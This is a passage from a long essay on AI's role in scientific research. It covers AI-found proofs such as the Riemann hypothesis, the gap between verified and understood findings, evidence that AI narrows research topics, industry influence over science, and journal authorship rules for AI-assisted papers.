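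The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, requires formal publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and international acceptance, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). Those rules suit proofs that experts check by reading. Once software has verified a proof, the two years may be more useful for understanding it.

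On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a second attempt on the hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Torres recounts that within hours, readers told Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find. People may need months to check even a proof they can read, and they may still miss mistakes.

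### Verified findings and understood findings

Under a distinction that Heidari and Mohseni draw, the Riemann hypothesis is a verified finding, a claim whose correctness has been checked by methods the research community accepts. An understood finding is a verified finding that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. In mathematics, they want people to be able to identify a proof's key ideas, criticise it, reproduce the argument without the machine and extend its methods to new problems. They count verified results as only potential progress until then. (Why understanding should matter so much is a separate question.)

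Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for managing the gap. The first would require authors who publish a result that AI found to label it with whether anybody can explain why it is true. A yes-or-no label would fit the Riemann proof badly, since Alpöge can explain some of it. Heidari and Mohseni accept that understanding comes in degrees, so a useful label would name the parts that people can explain.

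Under the dependence rule, researchers must say when an argument relies on a finding that nobody understands. Number theorists have proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...", and all of these now hold without the "if". Researchers who use them would still have to mention the hypothesis. The Exponential Time Hypothesis shows why such a record is useful. Computer scientists had used that hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and because they normally stated the assumption, their colleagues could tell which results had lost their support.

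The third rule is about building understanding. Heidari and Mohseni want funders to pay for work that explains AI-found results, and institutions to credit it. Anthropic did some of this explanatory work for an earlier result by Claude on the zeta function. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the result to understand it and relate it to previous work, while another employee worked with Claude on a Lean proof.

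The last rule, priority, is to direct this effort first to findings whose failure would have serious consequences, findings that many others depend on, and findings that bear on what people should pursue. The first criterion matters less for a proof that Lean has checked, because such a proof is very unlikely to fail. The Riemann hypothesis should rank near the top under the second.

Companies don't have to follow any of this. Heidari and Mohseni approve of releasing results openly with machine-checkable proofs, but object to releasing them faster than the community can examine them. In October, OpenAI released results openly with such proofs, but too fast for the community to keep up.

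### Does understanding catch up?

How long it takes people to understand a verified proof has so far depended on the result. It took days for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. People understood the Euler equations proof when it was released, because it had been written by people for other people to read. For the Riemann hypothesis, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years, according to Torres. That proof is two weeks old, so nobody can say yet whether he is right.

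Tao's fear that an AI solution could spoil a problem has not clearly come true. Two months after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger one with no outside force, although their written proof was not yet complete. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that its disproof of Erdős's conjecture has inspired further work, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in thinking so. But Alpöge and Buckmaster were already experts in the method, and learning a new method from a proof that no person had planned would be a harder test.

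AI might help people understand such proofs. Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, invited readers to use AI to increase human understanding of mathematics instead of replacing it. The challenge is to work out what people can learn from an older problem about the arguments that rule out Siegel zeroes, which are hypothetical exceptions to a general version of the Riemann hypothesis. If models become as good at explaining proofs as they are at finding them, the gap could close quickly. Alpöge's 250,000 pages suggest that in November they were still worse at explaining proofs than at finding them.

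The results that stay unexplained may well be the less famous ones. Many number theorists will want to understand the Riemann proof, however long it takes. Few people may ever study a minor theorem from the October release, but someone may still build on it years later because the Lean code compiled.

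## Why should people direct science if AI becomes better at it?

Number theorists can use the Riemann proof without learning why it works, and doctors and engineers may soon use AI-found drugs and materials the same way. Heidari and Mohseni ask why people should go on doing science in that case. Many arguments for keeping people in charge rely on AI's mistakes, so they get weaker with each new model. Heidari and Mohseni instead assume that AI does the main work of research better than people do, with fewer errors, less bias and less wasted effort, though they don't assume that it shares human values.

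### An oracle that is always right

Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that correctly answers any question. It can supply a vaccine against a new virus or a proof of an old conjecture, but it never explains its answers, and people may be unable to work out the explanations for themselves. Heidari and Mohseni think people should use the answers. But nobody could say why the vaccine works, or continue the research if the oracle disappeared. Somebody would also still have to decide what to ask it.

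They conclude that one indispensable aim of science is lasting, shared human understanding of the world, in the service of human ends. They define understanding as having three parts. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim, along with its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the claim and reject it if necessary. Capability retention means that the research community can still do the work without depending wholly on one AI system.

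The lead researcher in the drug study could have comprehension without the other two. The agent could explain how it got from two million health records to 30 percent, and she could repeat the explanation at a conference. She might still never think to ask about the blood tests, and her group might be helpless if the company withdrew the agent. Heidari and Mohseni expect comprehension to survive in many cases, and think that relying too much on AI mostly erodes the other two.

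No single scientist has to understand everything. People can divide the understanding, as long as the community as a whole can check its claims and trains newcomers to do so. Human interests then determine which understanding is worth pursuing. Heidari and Mohseni give institutions and affected communities authority over the goals of research, and researchers authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

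They value understanding for three reasons. First, understanding how the world works is worth achieving for its own sake. Second, people who understand a system can anticipate and correct its failures. Third, understanding is necessary for collective self-determination, because a society governs itself only if it can decide together what to pursue, and it can't contest what it doesn't understand.

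The instrumental reason will probably persuade the most people, but Heidari and Mohseni's own assumption somewhat weakens it, because an AI that does science better than people presumably finds errors better too. They reply that accuracy on today's problems doesn't guarantee that a system will be accurate in new areas or that it is pursuing human aims, and that a check has little value if it depends entirely on the system being checked. This is a good reply for now. Heidari and Mohseni accept that the instrumental reason would weigh less if somebody found a way to confirm an AI system's reliability and aims independently. Their case would then rest mainly on self-determination, which won't persuade a reader who is content to be governed well by something nobody can question.

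### Does slower science cost lives?

Heidari and Mohseni answer five objections. In a disclosure statement, Heidari credits Claude with identifying four of the main ones and suggesting the wording that became their definition of understanding. This is consistent with their view that people may adopt an AI's suggestion if they can defend it themselves.

The first objection is that if AI working alone could cure a disease two years sooner, insisting on human-led research would kill patients. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (Salatino, Scherp and colleagues, 2026) describes a cancer cure that has passed animal and human trials but that nobody can explain, and asks whether people would give up their place in science for it. It also mentions a counter-movement that puts the joy of doing science above curing cancer. That priority would be hard to defend to a patient,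 and Heidari and Mohseni don't argue for it.

They would release the cure. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still use lithium that way. The principle limits only what science records as understood, and the explanation can follow later. This works well for a new drug, because clinical trials take years and researchers can study the mechanism while they run.

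It works less well when the effort to understand slows the research, for example because junior researchers spend weeks on analyses that an agent could finish in minutes. For such cases, Heidari and Mohseni propose an "urgent-need track". People would still set the goals, but a society could put off understanding if the stakes were exceptional. The people affected, or their representatives, would have to approve the delay democratically, researchers would have to disclose it, and the results would get priority for later explanation.

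Most deaths from disease don't occur in exceptional circumstances, though. If an illness kills 20,000 people every year, a two-year delay means 40,000 more deaths, even if no one declares an emergency. Heidari and Mohseni concede that a drawback remains, since money spent explaining a treatment that already works can't be spent finding the next one. The objection therefore partly succeeds. It gives no reason to abandon understanding altogether, but pursuing understanding can delay treatments, and Heidari and Mohseni don't say how much delay would be too much.

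### Trusting what nobody can check

Scientists have always relied on work they can't check. A physicist on a large experiment trusts her colleagues' calibrations, and a doctor trusts the chemist about what is in the pill. The philosopher John Hardwig called this "epistemic dependence" in 1985. If it is acceptable between people, it may be acceptable with AI too.

Many philosophers hold that depending on others for knowledge requires trust, and that people can trust only those who answer for their actions. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that AI is different because if nobody knows how a neural network reached its output, there is nobody to trust about that step. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies that dependence on a machine requires reliability instead. The example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting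 the shapes of proteins. Nobody can follow in detail how it works, but it won CASP, an international competition in predicting protein structure (Noble, 2026, *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*). For Ortmann, scientists can depend on a system if trustworthy researchers have tested it and established that it is reliable for the given use.

*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that AlphaFold's predictions are scientific knowledge even when no experiment has confirmed them and nobody can state the principles behind them.

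Heidari and Mohseni allow that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but they count understanding as a separate aim. When a scientist defers to a human expert, someone in the community still has that understanding and colleagues can question them, which isn't the case when everyone defers to an AI system whose output no one understands.

Ortmann is right on the narrower question of whether scientists may rely on AlphaFold, but a research agent would struggle to meet Ortmann's standard. Researchers can compare a predicted protein with a structure measured in the laboratory, but when an agent discovers a new link between a drug and a disease, they have no known answer to compare it with. The standard also requires people skilled enough to design and run good tests, so it gives little support for doing science without them.

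*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* distinguishes discovery, when researchers want ideas, from justification, when they need grounds for believing one. An opaque model can be very productive in discovery but a serious liability in justification. Opacity was not a problem with the liver-fibrosis drugs, because the team could see in the laboratory which ones worked without knowing why Co-Scientist had suggested them. It is a problem with the 30 percent figure in the drug study, because the agent's analysis is the only evidence for it.

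### Could AI join the community, or choose for it?

One could object that AI systems should count as members of the scientific community, so that whatever they understand is part of scientific understanding. Heidari and Mohseni first reply that this still wouldn't be human understanding. This reply comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the objector is asking why the understanding has to be human.

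Their second reply is better. Scientists are accountable for their claims because they have reputations to lose and colleagues who can sanction them. Current AI systems can't be held accountable in this way, although the companies that build them can be. Heidari and Mohseni point out that communities have changed their minds before about who belongs, and they don't rule out that communities could do the same for AI.

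Patients benefit from a doctor's understanding without sharing it, and they can ask another doctor if they doubt the first. An objector might add that humanity could benefit from AI's understanding in the same way. But if no person understood medicine, the second opinion would have to come from another AI system, which might have the same blind spots as the first.

The next objection is that an AI which understood human values perfectly could choose research questions better than people do. Funders and scientists now make most of these choices, with little input from anyone else. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI that gathers the public's preferences and proposes a research agenda. But they think people form their values partly by deliberating about them, so no complete set of values exists beforehand for an AI to learn. They compare the choice to an election. Even if an AI could predict the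 winner with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from people voting.

The comparison with elections overstates how much say the public has in science. Citizens vote, but very few have ever had a say in whether money goes to heart disease or particle physics, and an AI that consulted them might give them more influence than they have now. Heidari and Mohseni accept this as a reason to involve more people in the decision. They would also let AI make many routine choices under standards that people set. But a government can already demand reasons from the head of a funding agency and replace that person if the reasons are bad. A society that adopted an AI's agenda because the AI knew best would find it hard to demand reasons from the AI or to replace it.

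The last objection is that scientists have always given up some understanding. Most physicists couldn't derive the theory behind their own instruments, and most researchers couldn't do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni see two differences with AI. First, when scientists stopped doing a task in the past, specialists, toolmakers or teachers usually kept the understanding, whereas AI can take over a task without anyone keeping it. Second, earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, while AI can also do the judging. Both differences are real, but they describe what AI could do to science, and the objector can fairly ask for evidence that it is happening. A community that uses AI heavily and still trains people to do the work would have lost little.

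### The case for more automation

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), some of whom built the multi-agent research system Denario, argue for automation in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*. They think limited human attention is holding science back. Physicists can write down enormous families of theories of gravity, and biologists face vast numbers of possible interactions between genes. Researchers use intuition to pick a few promising candidates, often brilliantly, but leave most of the rest unexplored.

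AI could search much more of this territory. In one demonstration, the team asked Denario to find the hidden symmetries that keep certain modified theories of gravity free of "ghosts", unphysical components that can make a theory unstable. Denario found them on its own. Jimenez and colleagues believe such systems will change the scope of science as well as its speed.

They write that perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers in their own profession extend or recombine existing ideas, and that AI is superb at this. They want scientists to admit it instead of defending the work, and to concentrate on reframing problems, deciding which possibilities matter and taking responsibility for the direction knowledge takes. They also want regulation, arguing that traffic codes and driving licences helped make cars usable on a large scale.

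Advocates of automation and defenders of human-led science both want people to choose the questions and judge what the answers mean. Jimenez and colleagues even share the fear that people who hand over intellectual struggle to AI will lose the patience and tolerance for uncertainty that original ideas require.

They differ in what the human role depends on. Jimenez and colleagues partly rely on the limits of AI. They argue that scientific revolutions take imaginative leaps, and that no language model can replicate the sense of beauty that guides people towards the truth. They published this in June, and by late November Claude had supplied a key idea in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A proof is different from a new conception of space and time, and in September *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* still described profound conceptual leaps as something AI scientists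 had struggled to deliver. But if people direct science only because machines lack imagination, they will have to stop when machines acquire it. Heidari and Mohseni's argument doesn't have that problem.

### Knowing less than one thinks

A scientific community might lose its understanding without noticing. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes three ways this could happen.

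People overestimate how well they can explain things, an error called the illusion of explanatory depth. They often do this because they mistake having access to knowledge for having it themselves. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better, although nobody had explained it to them. In another, students who answered test questions with AI's help overestimated what they knew.

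The illusion of exploratory breadth affects whole fields. Scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis, but they are exploring only those that AI tools are good at testing. Something similar happened before AI, when online studies became popular in social science. Questionnaires in which people describe themselves became more common than measurements of what people do, because questionnaires are easier to run online.

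The third, the illusion of objectivity, is the mistaken belief that an AI tool has no point of view or represents all of them, when it actually reflects its training data and its developers. Messeri and Crockett compare science under these illusions to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to pests.

Much of their evidence on the first illusion comes from members of the public and students. Scientists may judge their knowledge of their own field more accurately, but this is less likely when an AI tool takes them outside it. Messeri and Crockett wrote before research agents were common, and they expected more capable and more human-like AI to make the problem worse because people would trust it more. They accept some uses of AI, and consider the risk low when, for example, researchers use it to write code they could have written themselves.

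In *After science*, Evans and Duede think that people's ability to control nature is starting to outpace their understanding of it. In the past, curiosity led people to understand nature, and control often followed. They fear that if AI provides control directly, scientists will have less reason to be curious, and curiosity produces new questions. Lithium and anaesthesia show that control without understanding is not new. But AI could make it the normal result of research, with so many unexplained successes that nobody gets round to explaining most of them.

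Explanations may not always be available either. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* raises the possibility that AI will express its findings in concepts that don't correspond to any human ones. Then even comprehension, which Heidari and Mohseni think is often feasible, would be out of reach.

### Do scientists who use AI study fewer topics?

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) provide the most extensive evidence on AI and the choice of research questions. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026, they analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

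There were too many papers to read, so the team trained a language model called BERT to identify the ones that used AI from their titles and abstracts. They trained it on papers from AI journals and conferences, as examples of AI research, and on a random sample of other papers. Twelve experts then labelled 1,320 papers without seeing BERT's classifications, with three experts judging each paper. Measured against their labels, BERT had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that were flagged. BERT flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent of the full set.

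Scientists who used AI tended to have more successful careers. They published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead a research project, compared with 8.7 years for the others. But teams on AI papers had fewer junior members, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89, which matters if scientists are to pass on their understanding.

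To measure the range of topics, the researchers used another language model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They measured how much of the space a batch of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63 percent less than batches of other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over two hundred subfields.

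Papers that built on the same earlier work also cited each other 22 percent less often when that work used AI. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" of researchers who gather around a popular topic and sometimes unknowingly duplicate one another's work.

The availability of data seems to be a major reason for the crowding. AI papers were concentrated in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's original impact and its priority for funders made almost no difference. Noble likewise observes that the earliest adopters came from fields with large, well-organised datasets. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data is necessarily scarce, may be neglected.

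### What the correlation can't settle

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves AI caused the success or the narrowing. Ambitious scientists at wealthy universities may adopt new tools sooner and would have done well anyway. The advantage persisted when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes this explanation less likely. It doesn't rule it out, because scientists with similar records may still differ in ambition or in the help they get.

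The 4.63 percent figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole now covers 4.63 percent fewer topics. Papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, would probably be more alike than papers chosen regardless of method, but that wouldn't show that the method had narrowed science. Fewer than one paper in a hundred was flagged as using AI, so the range of topics across science would shrink noticeably only if AI work displaced other work on a large scale. It might, because the career rewards give young scientists a reason to choose questions that suit the tools.

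Most of the AI in the study is also older than today's, including statistical classifiers from the 1990s and networks that recognise images. The results for the period since 2023, when scientists began using language models widely, point the same way, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary. BERT also missed any use of AI that a paper's title and abstract didn't reveal, which probably includes much of what scientists now do with chatbots.

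Another large analysis seems more encouraging. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and two of citation impact. The benefits depended on how scientists used AI, and research that adapted it creatively to the needs of a field scored well on both novelty and impact.

Both results can be true, because papers can each be original and still resemble one another. In an experiment that Heidari and Mohseni cite, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had people write short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another. The finding may not carry over fully to science, where data can lead researchers in different directions. Still, a thousand laboratories that ask the same model what to study next are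 in much the same position as the writers who used AI ideas.

### The companies that supply the tools

Heidari and Mohseni warn that if a few companies supply the AI systems that science depends on, the companies' design choices will make some questions easier to pursue than others. A company whose model is used in a thousand laboratories would then influence what they study, even if it doesn't intend to.

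Crockett (2026) argues in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* that scientists adjust their questions to fit what AI tools can do, and that as public money becomes scarce, they turn to technology companies for funding and so have reason to ask questions those companies like.

Companies can influence science without corrupting any scientists. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, explain that a company can find researchers whose sincere views suit it, fund them, and leave them alone. The funding helps their careers, and their research interests spread through the field. A company can also pay for sound research on other causes of the harm it is accused of. Coca-Cola, for example, has funded extensive research on how inactivity contributes to obesity.

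The same group then looked for signs of this in social media research, which depends on technology companies for data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 percent of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were especially common in research on why users share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms behave. This pattern is consistent with companies preferring to draw attention to their users, but the researchers can't show that company money caused it. Scientists who were already interested in users may have found it easier to work with the companies.

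That research was about social media companies themselves, whereas AI companies mostly supply tools for research on other things. An AI company has no obvious reason to care whether a biologist studies yeast or mice. It has a stronger interest in questions about AI itself and in showy results. In mathematics this year, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, not the mathematical community, decided which famous problems their unreleased models would attempt. The attention such work attracts can draw others to it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) states its finding in its title, though it covers AI research in general.

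A supplier can also refuse to serve a scientist. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Few people would object to that, but the company decided which biology went too far, and a scientist with a legitimate project on a dangerous virus may need its permission as much as a funder's. Heidari and Mohseni want open or publicly governed models for science, so that whoever holds this kind of influence answers to the scientific community. Such models would also need safeguards, and open ones are hard to restrict once people have downloaded them.

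### Could better AI widen the range?

Narrowing isn't inevitable. Heidari and Mohseni take the evidence of narrowing to be about current tools, and suggest that more capable systems could deliberately vary their assumptions and methods. Co-Scientist's little-studied target for liver fibrosis is an encouraging example, because a person following the literature would probably have looked elsewhere.

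*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests giving AI scientists something like curiosity by rewarding them for open-ended exploration as well as for solving the assigned problem. It also says that nobody yet knows whether these systems systematically favour certain kinds of ideas. Until someone finds out, it will be hard to design a correction for any such bias.

If the crowding comes from a shortage of data elsewhere, software that proposes more original ideas won't be enough to fix it. Hao and colleagues want AI that helps scientists observe and experiment, so that it produces data in neglected areas instead of analysing what is already plentiful. Robotic laboratories like the one that ran GPT-5's protein experiments are a step in that direction, although they are also biased towards questions that can be tested in small plastic wells.

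Jimenez and colleagues ask funders to support unorthodox methods and independent attempts to overturn results, and to track how varied the projects they fund are. Few funders do this now, and many institutional and political incentives reward the opposite.

Better AI would make it harder for people to choose which research to pursue. A laboratory that can afford five projects can manage the choice when its researchers have thought of twelve. If an AI system offers ten thousand plausible projects, already ranked, the researchers will be tempted to take the top five.

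## Who can be an author, and who answers for errors?

Authorship gives scientists credit, which they need for jobs, promotions and grants, and it tells readers who is responsible for the work. Credit and responsibility have usually gone to the same people, because whoever did the research was also best able to explain and correct it. A research agent separates the two, because it can do most of the work on a paper but nobody can hold it responsible for the result.

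### The four criteria

Thousands of journals follow the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria, and an author has to meet all of them:

1. Contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. Draft the paper, or review it critically for important intellectual content.
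3. Approve the final version.
4. Agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

People who meet only some of these criteria belong in the acknowledgements. Raising money, supervising the group in a general way or proofreading the text doesn't make anyone an author.

*The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* recounts that some researchers listed ChatGPT as an author in the winter of 2022–23, and journals hurried to write policies. ICMJE ruled that chatbots can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The people who submit a paper are therefore responsible for everything in it. *Where do I submit my next paper?* cites an analysis of 100 leading publishers and 100 leading journals.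 Of those with guidance on generative AI, 96 percent of the publishers and 98 percent of the journals barred listing AI as an author.

The table applies the criteria to the overnight drug study.

| Criterion | The research agent | The lead researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial contribution | Yes. It designed and ran the analysis | Probably. She suspected the link and supplied the records |
| Drafting or critical review | Yes. It wrote the manuscript | Only if she examines the manuscript critically |
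| Final approval | No. It can print the word "approved", but that isn't consent | Yes |
| Accountability | No | Yes, once she agrees to it |

The agent easily meets the two criteria about intellectual work but fails the other two, which are the only ones the lead researcher is certain to meet. If she had typed "find something publishable in these records", she would have contributed almost nothing to the conception either, and the paper would have no eligible author.

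Her junior colleague, who had until noon to look over the manuscript, isn't an author under these rules. She may have reviewed the text critically, but she had no part in the design or the analysis. If the paper turned out to be wrong, she would be safer named in the acknowledgements than listed as an author.

### An algorithm whose main ideas came from AI

On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their method finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. The best earlier method of this kind was slower by a factor that stays below five for any network anyone could build, but removing that factor had been a major open problem for decades. Aaronson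 (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that his wife Dana spent about two years on the problem.

He also quotes the paper's statement that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". According to the statement, the three researchers carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

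Whether this is authorship depends on the rule. The three clearly meet ICMJE's second, third and fourth criteria, but it is doubtful that they meet the first. Working on this problem counts somewhat toward conception, though the problem was already famous and the ideas for solving it came from the model. The first criterion doesn't cover verifying or simplifying someone else's argument. ICMJE wrote its rules for medical research, where checking has usually been a small part of the job.

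ICMJE doesn't govern theoretical computer science, but the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes some of the field's most prestigious journals, also prohibits AI authors. According to *Quick clarification on authorship*, OpenAI would have to name people as authors to publish its own AI-found results in ACM journals. If verifying and clarifying such results didn't qualify anyone as an author, papers reporting them could never appear in those journals.

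It would be better to count verification as a substantial contribution. Checking a model's argument can take longer than producing it, as it did for the attack on AES, and nobody can simplify a proof well without understanding it. Khanna, Putterman and Song can presumably answer a colleague's questions about their proof. They also said where the ideas came from, so the byline doesn't mislead anyone who reads that statement. A hiring committee that skipped it could still mistake the paper for evidence that they can solve decades-old problems unaided.

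Other papers fall between this arrangement and ordinary authorship. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) contains two theorems whose ideas the researchers developed in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra. They then verified the correctness and originality of everything in the paper. Even they would find it hard to say which ideas were theirs.

### Oversee, disclose, answer

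In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) defend the ban on AI authors by comparing a research agent to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage but isn't morally responsible for it, because small children can't yet act on moral principles. The parent, who should have been watching, may well be responsible. A research agent also causes events, but they argue that it doesn't understand moral duties and has no motivation of its own to follow them.

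They admit that some philosophers have a less demanding standard for moral agency, and that future systems might meet even a demanding one. The ban on AI authorship can stand for now without settling that dispute, because an AI agent has no reputation to lose.

A scientist who uses an AI agent has three duties. She has to oversee the agent throughout the project, treating it like a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism. She has to disclose what it did. After publication, she has to answer for the work by responding to questions, sharing data and code, and correcting the record when necessary.

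Resnik and colleagues also discuss papers with no eligible author. Some people would name the agent as the author and thank the human in the acknowledgements. Resnik and his co-authors would instead require people to contribute more from the start. If it's too late for that, someone could still qualify as an author by auditing the data, proposing another interpretation or reproducing the experiment. An audit is what an AI-written paper most needs, even if adding such work to earn a byline may sound contrived.

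Branas and Levine (2026) argue in *AI and authorship*, published in *PNAS Nexus*, that people must come up with the research question, formulate the conclusions, and assess bias and limitations themselves. They would let researchers delegate literature searches, choice of methods, coding and data analysis to AI. But they say that approving the output of a process that machines mostly directed is not enough for human control.

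The lead researcher would meet the requirement on the research question, since her team already suspected the drug, but she would have to set aside the agent's conclusion and write her own from the results. Other cases are harder to classify. The list allows AI to generate hypotheses but not ideas, and to clean and validate data but not to assess its quality. If an agent screens four hundred pairs of drugs and diseases and ranks one first, that could count as permitted hypothesis generation or as forbidden "seeding" of a research question.

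Branas and Levine want people to pose the research questions, partly because they think AI recycles what it was trained on, so its questions would become increasingly derivative. The spanning-tree algorithm counts against the claim that AI only recycles, because experts had looked for such a method for decades without finding it. It is weaker evidence that AI can pose original questions, since people had posed that problem long ago.

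### When no author can vouch for everything

Scientists already sign papers they can't fully answer for. In a medical trial run at dozens of sites, the statistician may not understand the biology, and the doctor who recruited patients in one city can't check the data from another. ICMJE still expects every member of a large group to meet all four of its authorship criteria and to have full confidence in the others' work.

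Levy (2024) argues in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* that many papers fail this standard, because often no single person, not even the lead author, understands both the whole argument and how each part supports it. ICMJE may mean only that authors must make sure somebody investigates any problem, but Levy replies that this criterion would be too weak, because a research coordinator who took no part in the science could meet it.

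He sees three options. Journals could drop the accountability requirement and give authorship to anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution, which would probably allow AI to be an author. They could enforce the strict standard, which would exclude AI and many people who now count as authors. Or they could hold each author accountable only for that author's own contribution, which would change current practice least and still exclude AI.

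Large teams are the closest precedent for research with agents, and they are a good reason to stop requiring one person to vouch for everything. But dividing accountability works only if a person answers for each part, so the lead researcher still has to understand the agent's analysis. When a critic questions the statistics in a big trial, the lead author can pass the question to the statistician, who chose the method and can defend it or admit a mistake. If the lead researcher passes the question to an agent, it may produce a fluent defence, but nobody's reputation depends on that defence being right.

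### Authorial warrant

*When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) offers a test for local accountability. An author has "authorial warrant" for a claim if they can understand, justify and defend it without treating the model's output as sufficient justification. In practice, they must be able to reconstruct the reasoning behind the claim. Authors need warrant only for the claims in their own contribution.

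The test doesn't require the ability to do the work from scratch, so Khanna, Putterman and Song could pass it even if they couldn't have invented their algorithm. The lead researcher could defend the 30 percent figure if she knew why the agent excluded patients with fewer than two blood tests and had checked whether the result holds without that exclusion, but not if her only explanation was that "the agent considered it appropriate."

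Mirończuk distinguishes routine delegation from cognitive delegation, in which a model's output becomes a basis for choosing or justifying something. Finding references can be either. It is routine if a researcher asks a model for possible references and assesses each one herself, but cognitive if she lets the model decide which sources are credible. Mirończuk allows cognitive delegation but requires her to evaluate the model's choice, for example by checking the sources or comparing alternatives.

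A supervisor or examiner could check for warrant by questioning an author live, while the author has no AI model to help. Mirończuk concedes that nobody has tested whether such questioning works or is fair. An articulate author might also answer well about an analysis she had barely examined, and a careful author might answer badly because she was flustered.

Formal proofs don't fit this account well. Levent Alpöge can justify the Riemann hypothesis by pointing to several independent proof checkers, but he can't reconstruct most of the 17 million lines that he and Claude produced. On a strict reading of the account, he lacks warrant for a theorem he has proved. It seems more sensible to let authors take responsibility for a formally verified claim if they can show that the formal statement is right and the checks are sound, and to have them say openly that they can't explain the rest.

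### Conferences and papers that credit AI

A few scientists have tried naming AI as an author. Agents4Science, a conference that Stanford University and the company Together AI organised in 2025, was the first venue to require it, according to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025). The rules, described in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), required an AI system to be first author and to contribute substantially to the planning, execution and writing. They allowed human co-authors, and every submission came with a checklist of what the AI had done.

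The conference organisers received 315 papers and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models reviewed the other 253, human experts also assessed the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48. Only five of those were fully AI-generated, according to *The Denario project* (2025), whose system wrote one of the five. So even at a conference built for AI authors, people contributed to about 90% of the accepted papers.

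*Pandora's Box* quotes Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney, who said before the meeting that "no human should mistake this for scholarship". He objected to treating science as a factory that turns data into conclusions. The organisers wanted to develop guidelines for responsible AI participation, and a conference with open rules and checklists serves that purpose better than AI-written papers that people submit elsewhere under their own names. But listing an AI as first author doesn't make anyone answerable for the paper.

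Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett report in *What does generative AI mean for science?* that a February 2026 paper by four theoretical physicists listed Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, which the physicists had used extensively. Weil, unlike ChatGPT, can answer correspondence about the paper. But he may not be able to defend the model's physics, in which case his name would add little to the accountability the four physicists already provide.

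By contrast, *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes how researchers used their system to automate parts of a study of how to train neural networks. They checked and edited the manuscript thoroughly and submitted it under human names to the ALIFE 2026 conference, which accepted it for a main-conference talk. They describe the system as a tool and themselves as responsible. At Agents4Science, a similar project might have listed the AI first, so a byline may reflect a venue's rules more than who did the work.

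### Should credit and responsibility go together?

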